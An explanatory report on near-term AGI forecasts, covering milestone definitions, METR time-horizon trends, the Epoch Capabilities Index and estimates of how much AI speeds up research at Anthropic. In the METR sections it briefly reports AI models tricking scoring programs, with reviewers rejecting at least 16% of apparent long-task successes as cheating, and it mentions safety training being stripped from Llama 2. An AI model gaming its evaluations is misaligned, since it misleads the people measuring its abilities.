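# Near-term AGI forecasts and whether capabilities would spread quickly after the first AGI

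## What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as writing software, preparing a lawsuit or running a research project. Several companies say they are trying to build it. People who forecast its arrival often claim both that somebody will build AGI within a few years and that other developers will have it soon after.

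The claim about dates comes partly from the AI companies. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined that prediction line by line in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also publishes regular forecasts. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought AI that could take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

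In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues from incentives that AGI would spread unless someone stopped it. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race to AGI can end: an agreement or an outside force stops it; one party builds strong AGI and stops the others; the racers destroy one another's ability to continue; or several carry on and reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at roughly the same time. To win, the first party to build AGI must therefore also stop the rest, "otherwise they will also obtain it". This is a decent reason to expect rivals to get there eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect them within months, because Aguirre assumes that the racers are close together and does not measure how close. Kokotajlo and colleagues do give a figure, imagining rivals three to nine months behind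 their fictional leading company. Lifland and colleagues add theft as a route, since they think China could probably steal the method if a company trains such a system soon.

The claim that AGI will arrive soon and the claim that its capabilities would spread quickly are independent. AGI could arrive in 2027 and stay inside one company for years because the company used it to pull ahead or block everyone else, or it could arrive in 2045 and be matched by three other developers within about a year. The arrival date depends on how fast the best systems improve, while the speed of spread depends on how far behind the next-best developers are and what they can copy, so evidence for one claim may not support the other.

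### Why there is no single arrival date

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two months later, the AI Futures Project still placed its main milestones in the future. The two groups may agree about what the model could do. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and a model could meet that definition while still falling short of humans at a good deal of work.

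Other definitions of AGI put its arrival even earlier or later. *AGI*, a short briefing from the evaluation organisation METR, collects several. On Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, which runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", early versions of ChatGPT already qualified as "Emerging AGI". Other people have defined AGI by $100 billion in profits, or by world output growing 10% a year, which even a capable system might take years to bring about. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question. When the host of the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* asked why superhuman AI should come in 2027, Lifland first asked him what he meant by superhuman, since the answer depends on the milestone.

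Careful forecasters therefore name narrower targets. The AI Futures Project uses three such targets. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher comes from the November update, and the wording below for Top-Expert-Dominating AI follows the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). "Powerful AI" is Anthropic's term, from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

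| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| METR's working definition of AGI | AI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months |
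| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | On virtually all cognitive tasks, AI matches or beats top human experts |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting up to weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |

AC and SAR are defined by an employer's hypothetical choice. A company could prefer its AI to its engineers even if the AI failed at some things the engineers do well, provided the AI was worth more overall. The AI Futures Project used to define its milestones differently. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, defined a superhuman coder as a system that could do the job of the best human coder in AI research, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Old superhuman-coder dates and recent AC dates therefore refer to slightly different events.

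AC should come first. Coding is part of AI research, and AI research is part of cognitive work, so a TED-AI is almost certainly a SAR, and a SAR is almost certainly an AC. The reverse doesn't follow, because deciding which experiments are worth running is a different skill from writing the code for them. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the usual reason to expect a short gap between SAR and TED-AI: a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. The length of the gap would depend on how much research can speed up without faster chips or experiments.

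METR's AGI is harder to place. It should arrive no later than TED-AI, because "expert" is a lower standard than "top human expert" and "vast majority" allows more exceptions than "virtually all". It might even precede SAR, if AI could handle ordinary professional work before it had the judgement of the best researchers. "Powerful AI" and TED-AI overlap, but neither includes all of the other. Anthropic's description covers only most fields, but it adds numbers and speed.

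This forecast is also the vaguest of the five, and Redwood Research turned it into something testable. Redwood takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate AI research fully or almost fully, take over nearly all of any given company's remote scientific work in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It counts the prediction as failed if AI is obviously incapable of any of this by the start of July 2027. To show what success would require, Redwood also sketched a timeline in which AI automates research engineering by December 2026 and all of AI research by February 2027, then becomes "powerful" in March. Writing in autumn 2025, Redwood gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance.

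### How to read a date

A forecast should be a probability distribution that divides 100% among the possible years, with some left for "never". A single date leaves out most of that information. Two kinds of single-date forecast are easily confused. The mode, or modal forecast, is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened.

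Here is a made-up forecaster, writing at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 16% | 38% |
| 2029 | 14% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031 | 8% | 70% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 85% |
| 2036–2045 | 9% | 94% |
| Later or never | 6% | – |

The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI, even while thinking there is a 78% chance that it will not arrive that year. The same forecast has a median of 2029, because the cumulative probability passes 50% only towards the end of that year.

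The mode comes before the median here because the distribution has a long right tail, since AGI could arrive decades late but not earlier than now. The AI Futures Project also expects that spending on chips and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly later on, so if AGI has not come during the years of fast growth, the remaining probability is spread thinly over many slower years. After readers missed the difference between mode and median in *AI 2027*, the project's best-known work, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

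The wording of forecasts can also make their probabilities unclear. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while phrases elsewhere such as "could" might mean 25%. Forecasters who seem to disagree can also hold similar views. Lifland and colleagues say that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, while Mowshowitz says the chance is under 50%, "but not so far under". They may differ less from each other than a single forecast does between milestones, since the same Lifland update gives TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author.

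The November SAR forecast also depends on there being "no substantial deliberate slowdown", an assumption that has become doubtful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model, the first stage of making it, until at least January.

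In the LessWrong post *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar estimated how much assuming no deliberate slowdown changes a forecast. A panel of forecasters had given a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, by law or by choice, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's dates, which made the TED-AI medians seven to nine months later. The figure is rough because the calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely however soon TED-AI is due. But it is large enough that a no-slowdown median and an all-things-considered median should not be listed in the same column.

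### Training, compute and weights

Most methods for forecasting when AGI will arrive count something that goes into making an AI model. An AI model learns from data or experience, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. It contains a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measures how wrong the network's guess is. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

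Compute here means the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much. Their fictional "Agent-1" takes 4 × 10²⁷, 200 times as much as GPT-4.

Compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less arithmetic. That is algorithmic efficiency, and forecasters combine the two:

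effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a chosen starting date. If a developer uses four times as much compute as last time, and better methods make each operation worth three of the old ones, effective compute has risen 12-fold. A rival using the old methods would need 12 times the original compute to match this. Treating the two factors as interchangeable is a simplification, because a method that triples efficiency in a small model may raise it by more or less than that in a large one.

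The AI Futures Project's model estimates when a company will reach the level of effective compute that AC would require. The project first set that level using AI's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, and now prefers to use how much AI speeds up engineers. Automated research matters so much to short forecasts because AI systems doing research could raise algorithmic efficiency, and so effective compute, without waiting for new data centres.

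Training produces what is essentially a file of weights. Producing the file may cost a fortune, but copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file, the network's design and enough hardware can run the model. Altering the model can also be cheap. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) cites someone who spent about $200 in server fees to remove the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released for download. A thief who steals the weights has a finished model, while one who steals only the training recipe, the knowledge of how to make such a model, still has to find the compute to train it.

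### Two meanings of "spread"

"AGI will spread quickly" can mean that other developers will soon match the first one, or that people and organisations everywhere will soon be using AGI. Either can happen without the other. One company with no serious rival could sell access to a billion customers over the internet while keeping its model's weights secret. Or five companies could all reach AGI and use it only for their own research, and the outside world might not know. Redwood Research raises a similar possibility, warning that public evidence about powerful AI could lag if companies do not quickly release their best systems.

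The case for rapid spread is easy to overstate if one confuses the two meanings of "spread". Aguirre's race argument is about rivals building their own AGI. The AI Frontiers essay is about copies of a finished system, and it argues that under current conditions AGI would almost inevitably become widely available through deliberate release, a leak or theft. A public release of the weights would give the system to both rivals and ordinary users, whereas theft by one government would add a competitor but perhaps no ordinary users.

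Widespread use also has its own limits. Redwood Research notes that an AI able to do any remote job might not be able to do all of them at once if there isn't enough compute to run the copies. METR says the effect on jobs and wages depends on how fast employers adopt AGI and on regulatory barriers to automation. Those barriers and delays in adoption would remain even if a rival developer caught up.

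## Projecting dates from measured AI capability

The simplest way to forecast AGI is to measure what AI can do now, see how fast that measurement has been rising, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that would count as AGI. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Part of its appeal is that most people have a rough idea of what a person can do in an afternoon or a month, whereas it is hard to say what an AI that scores 90% on an exam could do at work.

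### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate.

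METR sets out the remaining steps in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly certain success on short tasks to nearly certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the formula gives 50%), and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from one day to two.

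OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve through those two points has a k of about 0.8 and implies that GPT-5 would succeed at 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. Extrapolating the curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

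An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of tasks that length overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is the time a human would need, and when the AI finishes a task, it is usually several times faster.

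METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real work.

In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting others, for a total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the recent trend became steeper.

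| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of that change comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes progress look faster. But the original suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration. By October 2026, METR's fit since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

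The horizons have become hard to measure precisely. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite. Anthropic has since released better models. In November, METR judged one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

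### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

number of doublings = log₂ (target horizon / current horizon)

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings, which take 24 months at 105 days each. The table counts from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

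| Target | Doublings | 105 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months (spring 2027) | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 24 months (spring 2028) | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 36 months (spring 2029) | 41 months (September 2029) | 72 months (spring 2032) |

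Raising the target from one work-month to ten work-years, a 120-fold increase, delays the date by only two years at the fastest pace and four at the slowest. People with very different ideas of what AGI requires can therefore end up with similar dates. The date also depends on the starting point. Mythos Preview's interval spans 2.7 doublings, which take 9 months at the fastest pace and 19 at the slowest.

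The method gives short timelines unless the trend breaks or the target falls short of AGI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and concluded that at least one of three things must be true: AI could max out METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without being AGI, the fast growth would soon end, or AGI was on track for the late 2020s.

### A wider index

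METR's tasks are mostly about software, and AI companies have worked especially hard on coding, so the acceleration since 2024 could be peculiar to that field. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a check. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Epoch can't simply average the scores, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. It assumes instead that every model has a single underlying ability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

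expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates the model abilities and the test difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This allows two models that have never taken the same test to be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale with reference models, including the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

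Progress on the ECI also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. That makes it less likely that METR's faster trend merely reflects its choice of tasks, although the two measures overlap because both include coding. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the ECI's post-2024 trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed a bigger jump.

The ECI is less help with the date of AGI, because nobody knows what score AGI would have. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that one point on a benchmark, unlike one degree Celsius, isn't always the same size of increase. Scores can therefore rank models without showing whether AI progress is speeding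 up or by how much.

Hours have some of the same problems, though they look like a better unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that the logarithm of human time tracks a task's difficulty for AI well overall, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling in that range may not add the same amount of difficulty as a doubling elsewhere, so the underlying rate of progress could change even while the doubling time stays constant.

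### Which horizon would count as AGI

METR's working definition of AGI includes expert projects that last months, which suggests a target horizon between a work-month and a work-year. But the horizon is measured in a few technical fields, while the definition covers the vast majority of non-physical work. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a day's work in any job.

One reason is that the people METR times are skilled but lack context on each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Somebody who has worked on the same code for three years may need an hour for what takes a newcomer a day. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

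Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If some essential kind of work had a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's and improved at the same rate, it would be ten doublings behind. A forecast based on software alone would miss that delay, which is about three years if each doubling takes 105 days and nearly six if each takes seven months.

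The forecast also depends on the required success rate. By the estimates that Todd used, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on one-hour tasks. The gap is nearly four doublings in task length, so a forecaster who requires 80% should add a year or two. The right threshold depends on the work. An AI that succeeds half the time is very useful if its work is easy to check and failure is harmless, because one can run it again, but even 80% is far too low for steering a cargo ship.

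### Tasks that the AI can check for itself

AI time horizons differ more between kinds of software work than some forecasters expected. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research looked at software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. It estimated that 50% horizons on these tasks were around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. It had expected a factor of about four. For publicly available models on 1 March 2026, it guessed that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years.

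METR can also score finished attempts at its tasks automatically, but the AI may have no good way to measure its own progress while it works, which would explain the large gap. When it can measure its progress, it can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes some time, but the tests usually expose it. Companies can also train AI on such tasks more easily, because the same checks show which attempts to reward.

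Redwood tried this on two software projects that might each take a human 3 to 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, it made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. These figures are one researcher's estimates of how long the work would have taken a human, not measured times. Still, bad guessing alone is unlikely to explain a 20-fold gap between the software and research results.

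Redwood thought in early 2026 that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. In November OpenAI published measurements of its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of three hours or a little less. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Success evidently depends a great deal on the type of task, as well as its length.

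Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to attack the whole approach. Since METR's suite can't measure the newest models well, Naam estimated their METR horizons from their ECI scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' own figures work out at about 12 and 9 minutes.

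The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index, not a METR measurement. Some company tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be very short however good it was.

Even a real 33-fold gap would not by itself refute a short forecast. It amounts to five doublings, which would delay a given horizon by about a year and a half at the fast pace or three years at the slow one. Defenders of the method can therefore accept that METR's horizons are too long for real work and still rely on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives them some support. In that analysis, which allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain human times, the horizons could be wrong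 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

This defence works only if the gap between METR's tasks and real work stays about the same size, and Naam argues that it is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the doubling time would itself be wrong for real work, and the projected dates would move later by much more than three years. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it concerns the method's weakest assumption.

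### Whether the trend should bend

The trend in time horizons may not be exponential. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that AIs succeed less often at longer tasks because they are equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute that the task would take a human. An AI that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under this model, halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon, so a steady exponential trend would require that rate to halve at regular intervals.

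The argument for an upward bend is that an AI which reliably notices and fixes its own errors could keep working almost indefinitely. The skills that get it through a three-month project might also get it through a six-month one. If so, each doubling of project length would be easier than the last. Redwood thinks this has already happened with easily checked software.

If the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 18 months, instead of 24 at a constant 105 days each. The shrinking doubling times also add up to a finite total of 1,050 days, so the horizon would pass every length, even a thousand years, in just under three years. Nobody should take that literally, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on a curve that the existing data barely constrain.

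A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't work like this. A junior developer who can finish a two-week feature alone isn't necessarily ready to plan a project of a million lines of code, because longer projects need different skills, such as design and planning, as well as more persistence. That seems right about people, and it fits Redwood's own finding that AI's judgement improves more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. The bend may be real only for work that an AI can break into small, testable pieces.

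METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the test of fit leaves out all the models with the longest horizons. Results since March 2025 are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below it at 80%.

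The trend could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. The paper's best guess was a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. If the horizon doubled every 105 days for one year and every seven months after that, it would reach one work-year in spring 2029 instead of spring 2028.

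### Running out of tasks

METR may not be able to tell whether growth in AI time horizons is speeding up or slowing down. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it timed humans on only five of them. The longest takes about 30 hours. Once an AI can do nearly everything in the suite, its measured horizon depends on the few tasks it still fails, which Redwood notes aren't very typical of software work. Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

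The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build them. But timing three people on a work-year task would require three years of skilled labour, and the AI that METR wanted to measure would be obsolete by the time they finished. Estimating the times would take less labour, but the figures for the longest tasks would then depend partly on opinion.

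In November METR published a broader set of tests, some far longer and some more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. They fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is METR's own job, and its staff found none of them useful, so there isn't yet a trend to extend on that task.

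## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI capabilities are likely to improve faster than past trends suggest if AI is speeding up its own development. Forecasters describe this effect with two numbers. Labour uplift is how many times faster AI researchers work with AI's help, and progress acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than before. Progress acceleration is smaller than labour uplift because progress also depends on computing power. Even if AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute, the experiment may still take a week to run.

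### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

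METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR's graph shows the AECI rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which would put the earlier rate at about 15 points a year.

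| Estimate | Progress acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for possible flaws in the method. Other methods give figures as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise.

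METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers distorts the comparison.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. They then moved their forecasts earlier. AI was not yet doing the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

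### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and list the subjects. According to Bot Mutiny, these included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

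Readers can therefore check little of this. The AECI graph is public, so anyone can leave out some models, draw a different trend line and see how the slope changes. But they can't check the 80% this way, because *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that METR's hidden case is stronger than its public one. That is plausible, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

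How far to trust METR's judgement depends partly on its independence from AI companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

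Anthropic's figures moved in the same direction. In August, the company said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

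The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

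### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

Suppose that software, meaning better algorithms, used to supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, software must supply its old share plus all of the extra progress, which is as much again as the old total:

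required software speed-up = (1 + s) / s

Software must now be improving 3 times as fast as before if it used to supply half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

The next step goes from software to the people who write it. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, using a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

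pace of software progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, making software improve 3 times as fast takes 9 times the labour. Cotra's range of a 2 to 3 times speedup in software progress therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The same arithmetic works for smaller accelerations. If AI makes overall progress *a* times as fast, software must improve (*a* − 1 + *s*) / *s* times as fast. The last row of the table uses the estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models, with 80% of the extra 0.4 attributed to AI.

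| Acceleration due to AI | Labour uplift if software supplied half of progress | Labour uplift if software supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Cotra finally accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers generally make the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses these up sooner. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this, but human staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to hold progress at its new pace.

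Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose research effort (labour and compute combined) previously had to grow by 50% a year to keep software improving steadily. If software improves 2.5 times as fast for six months, it goes through 15 months' worth of ideas. Effort then has to be about 36% higher than its old growth would have made it, in addition to the original 2.5-fold increase. If labour has to supply the whole increase, the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 11.

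Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of about 10-fold, with the caveat that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold. A 10-fold uplift would have a much larger effect than ten times as many staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. It would be like giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes.

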